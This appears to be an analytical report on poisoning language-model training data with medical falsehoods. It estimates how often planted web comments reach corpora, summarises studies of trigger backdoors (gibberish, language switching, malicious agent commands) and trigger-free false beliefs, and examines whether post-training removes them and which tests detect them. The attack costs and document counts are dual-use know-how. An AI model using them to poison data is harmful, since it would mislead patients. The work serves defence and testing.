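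Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training on them. To see what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four kinds of planted text, using between 257 and 310 pages for each:

| Planted text | What they looked for after rewriting | Pages where it survived |
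|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer linked to a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the text that depended on exact characters, but it kept about two thirds of the ordinary claims. A model asked to paraphrase a passage is supposed to preserve its meaning, including any false statements. Rewriting also kept 70% of the harmful answers, although it removed most of their triggers. If a developer rewrote every page, the inclusion probability for an ordinary claim would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The rewritten claim might also be more fluent than the original.

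Graf and colleagues tested claims about companies, not doses or treatments, so their experiment doesn't measure how often a rewriting model would correct a well-known medical falsehood or introduce an error into a correct dose.

### How reliable the estimate is

**Access to comment sections.** The 3.4% figure covers all pages with comments, including those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) had a form that didn't require an account. If an attacker could use only those forms, the inclusion probability would be about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents into the corpus would take around 820,000 attempts. Spam filters and human moderators would block some of the remaining comments, but neither is visible in a stored page. An attacker could, however, create accounts on some of the other sites.

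The estimate also starts with pages that Common Crawl has already copied. A real comment has to stay up until the crawler returns, which may take a long time for a page that rarely changes.

Removing duplicates could lower the figure further. Graf and colleagues found that this step made no difference, but their sample came from a single crawl. The *Olmo 3* pipeline combines many crawls, and removing duplicates cut its collection from 38.8 billion documents to 9.8 billion. If the crawler has copied a page ten times and the planted comment appears only in the last two copies, the software may well keep one of the eight copies without the comment.

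**Other filters.** Dolma 3 is only one pipeline, and others differ greatly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through their own reconstructions of three other public pipelines. Putting their results in place of the 5.5% gives a rough idea of how much the choice of filter matters:

| Pipeline | Pages that pass | Inclusion probability | Attempts for 250 documents |
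|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 5.5% | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 0.21% | 120,000 |
| C4 | 15.3% | 0.37% | 67,000 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 0.005% | 5.1 million |

The last three rows are approximate because Zhang and colleagues tested pages of every kind, including many without comments. The DCLM figure is especially uncertain because it depends on about four surviving pages. DCLM also rejected almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb had accepted, so its strictness doesn't show that it is better at detecting false text.

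Zhang and colleagues also tested on a small scale whether such simulations predict what happens in practice. They checked eight websites that opponents of AI run to feed crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense or text containing deliberate errors. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of these sites and nothing from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers.

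They then searched part of FineWeb for pages from one of the three sites. Common Crawl had copied 36 of the site's pages in the two 2025 crawls they searched, and their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3% of such pages, so they could expect to find about one, and they found one. Text meant to disrupt AI training has therefore reached a public training corpus, but one page is too few to confirm the 3% rate precisely. The people who ran the tools also owned these sites, so the test doesn't measure how many comments get past a moderator.

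**Private crawlers.** Companies don't reveal what their own crawlers collect, so Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl as a stand-in. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) calls it the best available version of the crawlable web but says its coverage is incomplete and uneven. A company's own crawler might skip comment sections, or it might run each page's code and collect comments that Common Crawl misses. The true figure for a closed model could be lower or higher than 0.13%.

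### Health pages and smaller languages

Graf and colleagues don't give a separate estimate for health pages, and each of the three probabilities could differ for them. Many hospital and government pages have no comments, which would lower the first probability. Patient forums consist almost entirely of text from users, and extraction software is more likely to keep a forum post than a comment at the bottom of an article, because the post is the main content. The filters may also remove a smaller share of health pages than of most others, since *Towards Safer Pretraining* found that the share of health pages rose after filtering.

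A checker could use topic labels to select health pages and repeat the calculation for them, but the sample would have to be large. If a tenth of the 181,857 pages were about health, around 620 health pages would have comments, and at the overall rates only about 24 would keep a planted comment to the end. A chance difference of ten pages would change the result by about 40%.

The calculation is very different for PubMed because nearly all the protection comes before publication. A developer who takes all of PubMed Central will probably include any false article in it, so measuring the later steps is of little use.

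The estimate for comments also applies only to English, because Dolma 3's language filter removes pages in other languages. Developers building a corpus in Latvian or Swahili would keep a different set of pages. Less text exists in those languages, so the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share, as it does in English text about a rarely mentioned drug.

Smaller languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues repeated their analysis for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The share of articles open to a timed edit ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied.

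Large-scale planting in several languages may already be happening, though the known example is political. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, discusses the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to influence language models than to reach human readers. Its operators control the websites, so they don't have to post in comment sections, where moderators could delete their text. TildeOpen's developers were able to exclude the network's domains from their training data because investigators had already identified the sites. Identifying a network that sells false cures in a language few researchers read may take longer.

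## Estimating how much false text changes a model

A false article that reaches the training set may not noticeably change the model. The best medical evidence on how much false text it takes to do so comes from the *Nature Medicine* experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a small model's training tokens with false articles about vaccines. The model then wrote harmful passages more often. But they didn't turn that model into a chatbot, and experiments that include post-training have produced conflicting results on how much of a planted effect survives it.

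### False articles in The Pile

Alber and colleagues attacked some of the 60 medical concepts they had counted in The Pile, including some from each of the three fields, and kept the others as controls. For each attacked concept, they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 5,000 false articles averaging 600 tokens. That came to 50,000 articles per field, which implies ten attacked concepts in each. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. The team generated all 150,000 within 24 hours, according to Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

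The articles resembled research papers but contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down the risks of an operation. OpenAI's safeguards didn't block them. Alber and colleagues suspect that such safeguards rely too much on detecting alarming words, and subtle medical falsehoods can be written without those.

The team then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one on The Pile as it was and six on poisoned versions. The poisoned versions covered the three fields at rates of 0.5% and 1%. The paper's supplement shows that these rates are shares of all the training text, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the relevant information on a topic. Each training step used roughly 1.05 million tokens, of which an average of 5,242 came from the false articles at the 0.5% rate and 10,484 at the 1% rate.

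These are very large amounts of false text. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, so at 1% about 314 million tokens were from false text. Fifty thousand false articles contain only 30 million tokens, so the model would have trained on each article about ten times. There was roughly one token of planted medical text for every 14 from PubMed Central.

The models had no post-training and weren't suited to answering questions, so the team gave them short openings to continue. Each opening named a concept and usually an aspect of it, such as its treatment or risks. Clinicians read hundreds of these continuations from poisoned and clean models and judged whether they could harm a patient.

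The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages about the attacked concepts and, according to TechSpot, about medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted. The false articles may have included errors about those subjects too, since an article about one drug usually mentions other drugs and conditions. Or the models may have learned to write confident bad advice in general. The experiment doesn't show whether either explanation is right, and the effect might not spread to untargeted subjects if the training data contained much less false text.

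### The smallest dose with a measurable effect

To find out how little false text would affect a model, the team switched to a single subject, vaccines, and lowered the share of false text in steps. They also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on 104.7 billion tokens. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper as quoted by Tangermann. The replacement text consisted of 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, and cost $5 to generate.

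The sentence doesn't specify whether 4.8% is a relative increase or percentage points, but only percentage points make sense. If a fifth of the clean model's passages were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise that to about 21%, and the clinicians would have had to read more than 10,000 passages from each model to detect the difference, but they read hundreds. The poisoned model therefore wrote roughly one extra harmful passage in every 21. That is a serious failure for a source of medical advice, but the claim in Tangermann's headline that "the whole thing" becomes compromised is an exaggeration.

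TechSpot gives a different figure for the same poison rate, reporting that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The 7% figure could be the total rate of bad answers, or come from the smaller model. The 4.8% figure must belong to the 4-billion-parameter model, the only one trained on about 100 billion tokens.

The statistical evidence at this dose is also modest. Carew's summary for clinicians gives a P value of 0.03836. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one comparison out of 26. Since the team tried several doses, this result would be weak on its own, but the larger doses also increased harm, which makes it more believable.

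The clean model was also trained on some false medical text. *Diagnosing our datasets* estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma support a link between vaccines and autism. At 600 tokens each, they would contain about 28 million tokens, or roughly 0.001% of Dolma's approximately three trillion. The web may therefore already contain about the same share of false text on this one claim as the experiment added, even without an attacker. Alber and colleagues measured the effect of adding planted text to that background.

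The experiment is hard to apply to current chatbots for several reasons. Both model sizes are tiny by present standards. Carew considers it a significant limitation that all the training text came from one corpus, The Pile. The Pile has far more medical literature than most corpora, and that literature might have counteracted some of the poison. If so, the same dose could do more damage in a corpus made mostly of web pages. One language model also wrote all the false articles, so they were probably more alike than the misinformation that people write.

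Testing a model by having it continue a text also affects the results. A model without post-training continues whatever kind of page the opening suggests. If the opening looks like the start of a dubious health blog, the model may write one, even if it would assign a higher probability to the correct answer in a textbook. A chatbot is trained further to answer as a careful assistant. That training could suppress such passages, but it could also leave the false information intact and make it sound more authoritative.

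### What 0.001% means in a larger corpus

A poison rate of 0.001% sounds equally small for every corpus, but it represents very different amounts of text:

| Corpus | Training tokens | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Articles of 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1.3-billion-parameter models above | 31.4 billion | 314,000 | 520 |
| The 4-billion-parameter models above | 104.7 billion | 1.05 million | 1,750 |
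| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 20 million | 33,000 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion | 59 million | 98,000 |
| A corpus six times as large as Dolma 3 Mix | 36 trillion | 360 million | 600,000 |

Alber and colleagues give slightly higher numbers, 2,000 articles for their own model and 40,000 for Llama 2, because they assume about 500 tokens per article. They estimate that the Llama 2 attack would cost under $100. At the same price per article, 600,000 articles would cost about $1,500 to write.

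Getting 360 million tokens of false text into the corpus would be much harder. If an attacker used web comments of about 50 tokens each, 7.2 million of them would have to end up in the corpus. With one comment per page and a 0.13% chance of each being included, the attacker would have to post on 5.5 billion pages, about two and a half times as many as Common Crawl copied in October 2026. An attacker who controlled websites could publish long articles instead, but hundreds of thousands of them would still have to pass the filters.

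That obstacle largely disappears if a fixed number of documents is enough to influence a model, regardless of how much text it is trained on. In that case, 1,750 articles might influence a model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

### A fixed number is enough for simple backdoors

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents. In this experiment by Anthropic and its British partners, 250 documents planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish.

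Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty (−log p) per token. Perplexity is low for coherent text and very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, because the text had noticeably degraded by then. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all four sizes of model at the end of training.

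The larger models trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects might have cancelled out. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The backdoor remained about as effective, so a fourfold change in clean text made little difference when the model's size stayed the same.

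Souly and colleagues also tested a different backdoor, teaching a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a separate test on post-training data, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

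All of these attacks used triggers, so the pattern may not hold for false claims about familiar diseases, which compete with other text on the subject.

### Do false beliefs need a fixed number too?

Graf and colleagues' results on planted brand preferences allow a rough test of this question, although their study wasn't designed to answer it. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models had proportionally more text. Some pairs of models therefore had about the same amount of planted text, although one corpus was around ten times as large as the other. The table compares four such pairs. The shift is how much more often, in percentage points, a pretrained model favoured the planted brand than a clean model of the same size did.

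| Planted tokens | Smaller model and poison rate | Shift | Larger model and poison rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000–600,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2–6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

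The larger models' poison rate was ten times lower, yet in three of the four pairs the results are within two points of each other, which suggests that the rate was not decisive. By contrast, giving the smallest model a tenth as much planted text in a corpus of the same size cut its shift from 9.5 points to 3.0.

The shift looks stable across model sizes mainly at a rate of 0.1%, where it was about 20 points and had probably reached its ceiling. At 0.001%, it rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as much planted text. The amount of planted text therefore seems to matter more than the rate in these experiments, although the second row of the table suggests some dilution.

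The comparison has an important weakness, though, because the planted passages in these runs were short exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", the same format Graf and colleagues used to test the pretrained models. Such labels are uncommon on ordinary web pages, so they may have acted partly as a trigger. Plain passages without labels, which look more like real comments, shifted preferences by 17 to 20 points. But Graf and colleagues tested these only at the 0.1% rate, where the effect may have reached its ceiling, so the results can't show whether the amount or the rate matters for ordinary prose.

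The planted text was also repetitive. Each run used only 40 passages, so at about 50 tokens per passage, the largest model would have seen each one around 260 times at the lowest rate and 26,000 times at the highest. The models still applied the preference to passages they hadn't seen, so they had learned more than the exact wording.

Researchers also deliberately give finished models false beliefs, usually to study how deeply a model can hold them. They continue the model's training on documents that treat an invented fact as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), the false belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and less plausible claims required more.

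*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an effect from fewer documents. The model, Qwen3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 40 false facts. It showed belief at a rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The two papers' facts and tests differ, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a belief develops gradually, with no single threshold like the 250 documents of the backdoor experiment.

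These numbers are probably too low for a well-known medical subject. The false documents came at the end of training, and the Qwen3 test used no other documents at that stage. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, some of which would contradict them. A few hundred articles probably couldn't make a model generate the claim that insulin doesn't treat type 1 diabetes, but they might be enough to make it generate an invented side effect of a new drug.

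False text also seems to change a model more when its wording varies. *Believe It or Not* compared training on 40,000 different documents with training on 2,000 documents repeated to fill the same number of steps. For one of the implausible claims, the rate of belief was 80% with the larger set and 50% with the smaller one. A myth retold in many different wordings may therefore influence a model more than a hoax copied word for word the same number of times, even before a developer removes duplicates.

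### Does post-training remove the effect?

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a planted belief that disappears at that stage would do little harm. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last in a chatbot. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then on examples of helpful and safe answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

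Some of the planted text, which had no trigger, favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons. After post-training, the poisoned models still preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did. When asked about the size of Texas, one 7-billion-parameter model answered that it was slightly smaller than California and gave incorrect areas for both.

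Zhang, Rando and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001%, but only for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. They didn't test planting false beliefs at rates below 0.1%. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests didn't measurably persist, so persistence depended on the type of attack.

Later results for trigger-free poisoning are more reassuring. At the 0.1% rate, the shift in Graf and colleagues' largest model fell from 19.0 points before post-training to 2.6 after it. The smallest model kept much more of its shift, which fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. These figures are averages over three pairs of rival companies, including Pfizer and Moderna, so they don't show how much the vaccine preference alone changed.

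The remaining shift in the largest model may be little more than noise. It was 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate, 3.3 at the middle one and 2.6 at the highest, so a hundredfold increase in poison made almost no difference. The test used 20 new passages for each pair of companies, or 60 in total, so two or three points correspond to only one or two passages. When the planted text had no labels, the largest model was 0.3 points below the clean one.

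Alber and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.1% and further trained it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, in ten passes through the set. This did not significantly reduce harmful passages. On the model with a 0.001% poison rate, they tried adding an instruction to follow the best evidence and supplying a relevant PubMed abstract. Neither significantly reduced harmful passages.

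The failure of those two remedies is weak evidence that the poison is hard to counteract. The 0.001% dose had only just produced a detectable increase in harm, so a remedy that removed the whole increase would have been equally hard to detect, and one that removed half would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. The model had also never been trained to follow instructions, so it might not have followed advice that a chatbot would. The further training on medical questions is a better test because the dose was a hundred times larger, but that training was much narrower than the post-training that developers give a chatbot.

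### A backdoor that grew stronger with size

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers planted a backdoor in pretraining that would make the agent run a malicious command after a trigger, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the main experiments used a poison rate of 0.1%.

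The backdoor survived post-training and worked better in larger models. With the more effective of two triggers, the final success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

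This is the opposite of the trend that Graf and colleagues found, and the sizes overlap, so model size alone can't explain the difference. Nor can the amount of poison. At a rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues planted about 100 million tokens, and Graf and colleagues planted about 52 million in their largest model. The experiments differ in other ways:

| Experiment | Trigger | Poison rate | Measure of success | Result after further training |
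|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, false comparisons | No | 0.1% | Higher probability for the planted answer | Bias remained in models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| Alber and colleagues | No | 0.1% | Clinicians' judgement of harm | No significant reduction at 4 billion parameters |
| Graf and colleagues | No | 0.001% to 0.1% | Higher probability for the planted preference | Shift of 2 to 3 points at 1.3 billion parameters |
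| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Mostly 0.1% | Malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts | Up to 92.7% success at 4 billion parameters |

The trigger is probably the main reason for the conflict. Clean post-training data doesn't include the trigger, so it gives the model no examples of a better response to it. But it contains many ordinary questions with balanced, helpful answers, and these can weaken a preference between two companies. A trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives, though. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning almost disappeared after clean preference training.

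The reported success rate also depends heavily on how success is counted. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)³², which is about 93% when q is only 8%. This method suits an agent that meets the trigger many times, since one malicious command can be enough. For a patient who asks a chatbot one question, the chance of a harmful answer on a single attempt is more relevant.

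Clean models never produced the malicious command, so even a few occurrences stood out. In the brand experiment, however, a clean model already favoured the planted brand about half the time, so a small remaining shift is hard to distinguish from chance.

Lowering the poison rate also greatly weakened the backdoor, though some of its effect survived even at the lowest rate. When Hu and colleagues cut the rate to 0.01%, using the less effective trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. They trained only one model at each of these rates and attribute the slight rise to noise.

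None of these experiments pretrained a model on a medical falsehood and then gave it the full post-training of a modern chatbot. For falsehoods about common conditions, the results of Graf and colleagues are probably the better guide, because the falsehood has no trigger and post-training is likely to include good answers on the subject. A falsehood about an obscure drug may be closer to the backdoor case, because if neither the rest of the corpus nor the post-training data mentions the drug, the model would learn about it almost entirely from the planted text.

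## Testing a trained model for false medical beliefs

Researchers say a model has a false belief if it gives a false statement a higher probability than the true alternative. Medical exams are a poor way to find these beliefs because they contain very few questions about any one drug or disease, so finding one takes a test aimed at a particular subject. Asking for the fact directly isn't enough, because the model's direct answer may not predict what it writes in a summary or which option it chooses.

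### Why exam scores hardly move

Alber and colleagues gave their clean and poisoned models the medical benchmarks that developers routinely use to compare models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | From professional exams such as the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | From Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Research questions to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" from a PubMed abstract | 500 |
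| MMLU | Clinical knowledge and professional medicine, two of its 57 subjects | 537 |

Language models tend to favour options in certain positions, so the team also averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the options. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that the poisoned models matched the clean ones. On its own, this is weak evidence about more capable models. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably scores little better than random guessing on a licensing exam, so poisoning could hardly lower its score.

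*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* makes a similar comparison with GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model that the company has since replaced. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it, which means training them further on a small dataset. For each of three medical tasks, one copy was trained on clean examples and another only on poisoned ones. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the tasks:

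| Task and training | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, clean | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| Vaccines, poisoned | 78.9 | 69.9 | 62.3 |
| Drugs, clean | 80.8 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Drugs, poisoned | 80.2 | 71.7 | 61.2 |

In the third task, recommending medical tests, the poisoned copy scored slightly higher than the clean one on both MedQA and MedMCQA.

The paper calls the poisoned and clean scores similar, which slightly overstates how close they are. The vaccine copy lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA and the drug copy lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA. Both losses are more than three times the standard error of the difference, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a tester who saw only the poisoned model's score would have no reason to worry. The drug copy's 61.2% on PubMedQA is well below the 67.7% of its clean counterpart, but close to the 61.6% of the clean copy trained to recommend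 tests. A low total also doesn't show which subject the model is wrong about.

A narrower falsehood would be even harder to notice. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, including four of the five about a particular drug. If poisoning makes it get all five wrong, its score falls from 80.0% to 79.6%. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, which is three times the drop. Detection could be harder still, because the five questions may not test the planted claim. PubMedQA may also miss a false belief, because it gives the model an abstract from which it can take the answer.

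*PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the training examples for 12 open models, targeting narrow tasks. In its most effective set-up, the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of the models, while scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one point. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false biomedical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's parameters rather than its training text. The researchers checked 1,025 such facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

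### Continued training on false facts

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested what happens when that text is false. The researchers used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible false alternative. For example, the false text called an inability to sleep "narcolepsy" instead of "insomnia". The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. The researchers trained each model on about 12 million tokens of these texts, then asked it about the facts in ten formats.

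When 10% of the training text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was 55% to 64%. The models trained only on these facts, at more than 200,000 tokens per fact, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much false web text would have the same effect. It is more useful for showing which tests detect the change.

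Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, barely changed after the extra training on false text. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% before this training and averaged between 23.6% and 25.5% after it, depending on the share of false text. At the highest shares, though, the model gave false answers to most of the questions about the 52 facts.

Scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, fell from 52.9% to between 36.7% and 40.8% for that model. When Churina and colleagues trained the same model for equally long on text without the falsehoods, its score fell by 15 to 17 points, about as much. Continued training itself therefore probably explains most of the loss at this size, although they attribute it to the false text. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, but they ran no such control for it.

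Asking a model to explain its answer is no safeguard. Early in their training on falsehoods, the models defended false answers fluently, for instance saying that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus has four protons, when it actually has two. When questioned in Russian, the models trained on English falsehoods gave more unclear answers and gave the false answer less consistently. The models' preferences often changed suddenly after staying stable for a long time, so a good result for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

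### From a false answer to a wrong decision

People usually ask a chatbot for summaries and advice that depend on a fact, not just for the fact itself. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model's direct answers predict what it says in such tasks. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They also trained a copy of each model on the same material with the true answer in place of the false one.

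The direct test compared the probabilities that a model gave to the true and the false capital. The other test was a game in which a program laid out eight city cards and asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program then picked the card that best fit the answers. The rule for picking never changed, so any difference in the picks came from the model's answers. The table gives average results for four of the eight models, in percent.

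| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card picked: truthful copy | False card picked: false training | Correct card picked: truthful copy | Correct card picked: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

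All eight models gave the false capital at least 95.8% of the time in the direct test, but their games ended on the false card at most 21.3% of the time. The program can correct one wrong answer out of seven, which explains part of this gap but not all of it. Even on a single question where the two capitals called for different answers, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful copies.

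The false training also caused errors that had no obvious connection to the planted fact. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, although it chose the false answer only 10.3 points more often. A mixture of true and false answers can lead the model to name a third city, which is neither the true answer nor the planted one. In medicine, a planted claim that one drug is safe could similarly lead a model to give muddled advice about which of several drugs to take.

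Some facts passed the direct test but still led to wrong decisions. With 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's pick changed from the true to the false capital, and 12 of 18 for the next larger model. Tian and Rizoiu played 25 games per case, so the pick changed in about 7% and 3% of the games on facts that had passed. The reason may be that the models' preference for the true capital had weakened, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead in average log-probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 for these facts.

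Training a model on a corrected fact doesn't always correct the decisions that depend on it. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in training. After researchers retrained the model on the truth, it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but only 10.8% of its games ended with the right card, which is worse than picking at random (12.5%). A copy that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same correction. In another experiment, the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, and the corrected model's games ended with the right card 82.7% of the time. The near-total failure is therefore probably not typical, but anyone who repairs a model should repeat the whole test, not only the direct question.

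These results required very heavy exposure to false statements, which made up about a third of the training tokens for the two smallest models. The experiments are good evidence that different tests can disagree, but they don't show how often ordinary web text leads to wrong decisions.

### A false story without its number

The second half of the study used real misinformation, in a much smaller amount. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that the police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

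Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text that included 100 passages from the false posts, 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies with corrected versions of the posts or neutral text instead. They ran each kind of training three times and gave each resulting model 12 open requests, such as writing a short news brief. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to requests that didn't mention arson.

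Only seven of the 15 false claims included the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of them. A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false arrest claims in 7 of 12 answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave 183. Passages that described charges led to none with either number.

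The number of false answers varied a lot between training runs, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12. Training on the truthful, corrected posts also did harm, as 18 of 36 answers then gave a wrong number of charges, about as many as after training on the false posts.

### Why the control needs truthful training

In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and a copy of the model on matching documents that correctly put it on the left. On all 12 test items about the spleen's location, each model preferred the location given in its training documents.

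On the full MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the original model scored 77.35%, the copy trained on the false spleen documents scored 69.35%, and the truthfully trained copy scored 69.56%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training. Without the truthfully trained copy for comparison, a tester would conclude that the false documents had done broad damage.

Only six of the 14,042 questions mention the spleen. Two of these ask where it is, and the model with the false belief got both right. Comparing the two models question by question wouldn't have revealed much either, because a few wrong answers about one organ would be hard to notice among hundreds of unrelated differences. Only the truthful copy was right on 232 questions, and only the model with the false belief was right on another 202.

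### A test for one drug

These results suggest how to test a model's knowledge of a single drug, such as methotrexate. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can be fatal. Before the test, a pharmacist would write down the correct answers to about five questions: how often to take the drug, who must not take it, which medicines it interacts with, which blood tests it requires and what it treats. The pharmacist would also write down the most dangerous wrong answers to each question, because the tester doesn't know which errors someone may have planted.

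| Part of the test | Example | Answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | How often should someone with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate? | 20 wordings, 5 times each, for each of 5 facts: 500 |
| Open summaries | Write a leaflet for a patient starting methotrexate. | 20 requests, 5 times each: 100 |
| Decisions | A patient with rheumatoid arthritis takes six 2.5 mg methotrexate tablets per dose. How many tablets will she need for 28 days? | 20 cases, 5 times each, for each of 5 facts: 500 |

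The direct questions should be worded in everyday and clinical language, and in any other language that patients use. They should include fill-in-the-blank questions and multiple-choice questions with the options shuffled, and they should alternate between brand and generic drug names. *When Helpfulness Backfires* used a dataset that pairs the two names for 550 common drugs. The same paper found that models don't reliably resist requests based on false medical claims, even when they know enough to recognise the error. A prompt that asserts the false claim therefore tests whether the model goes along with the user, rather than whether it holds the false belief.

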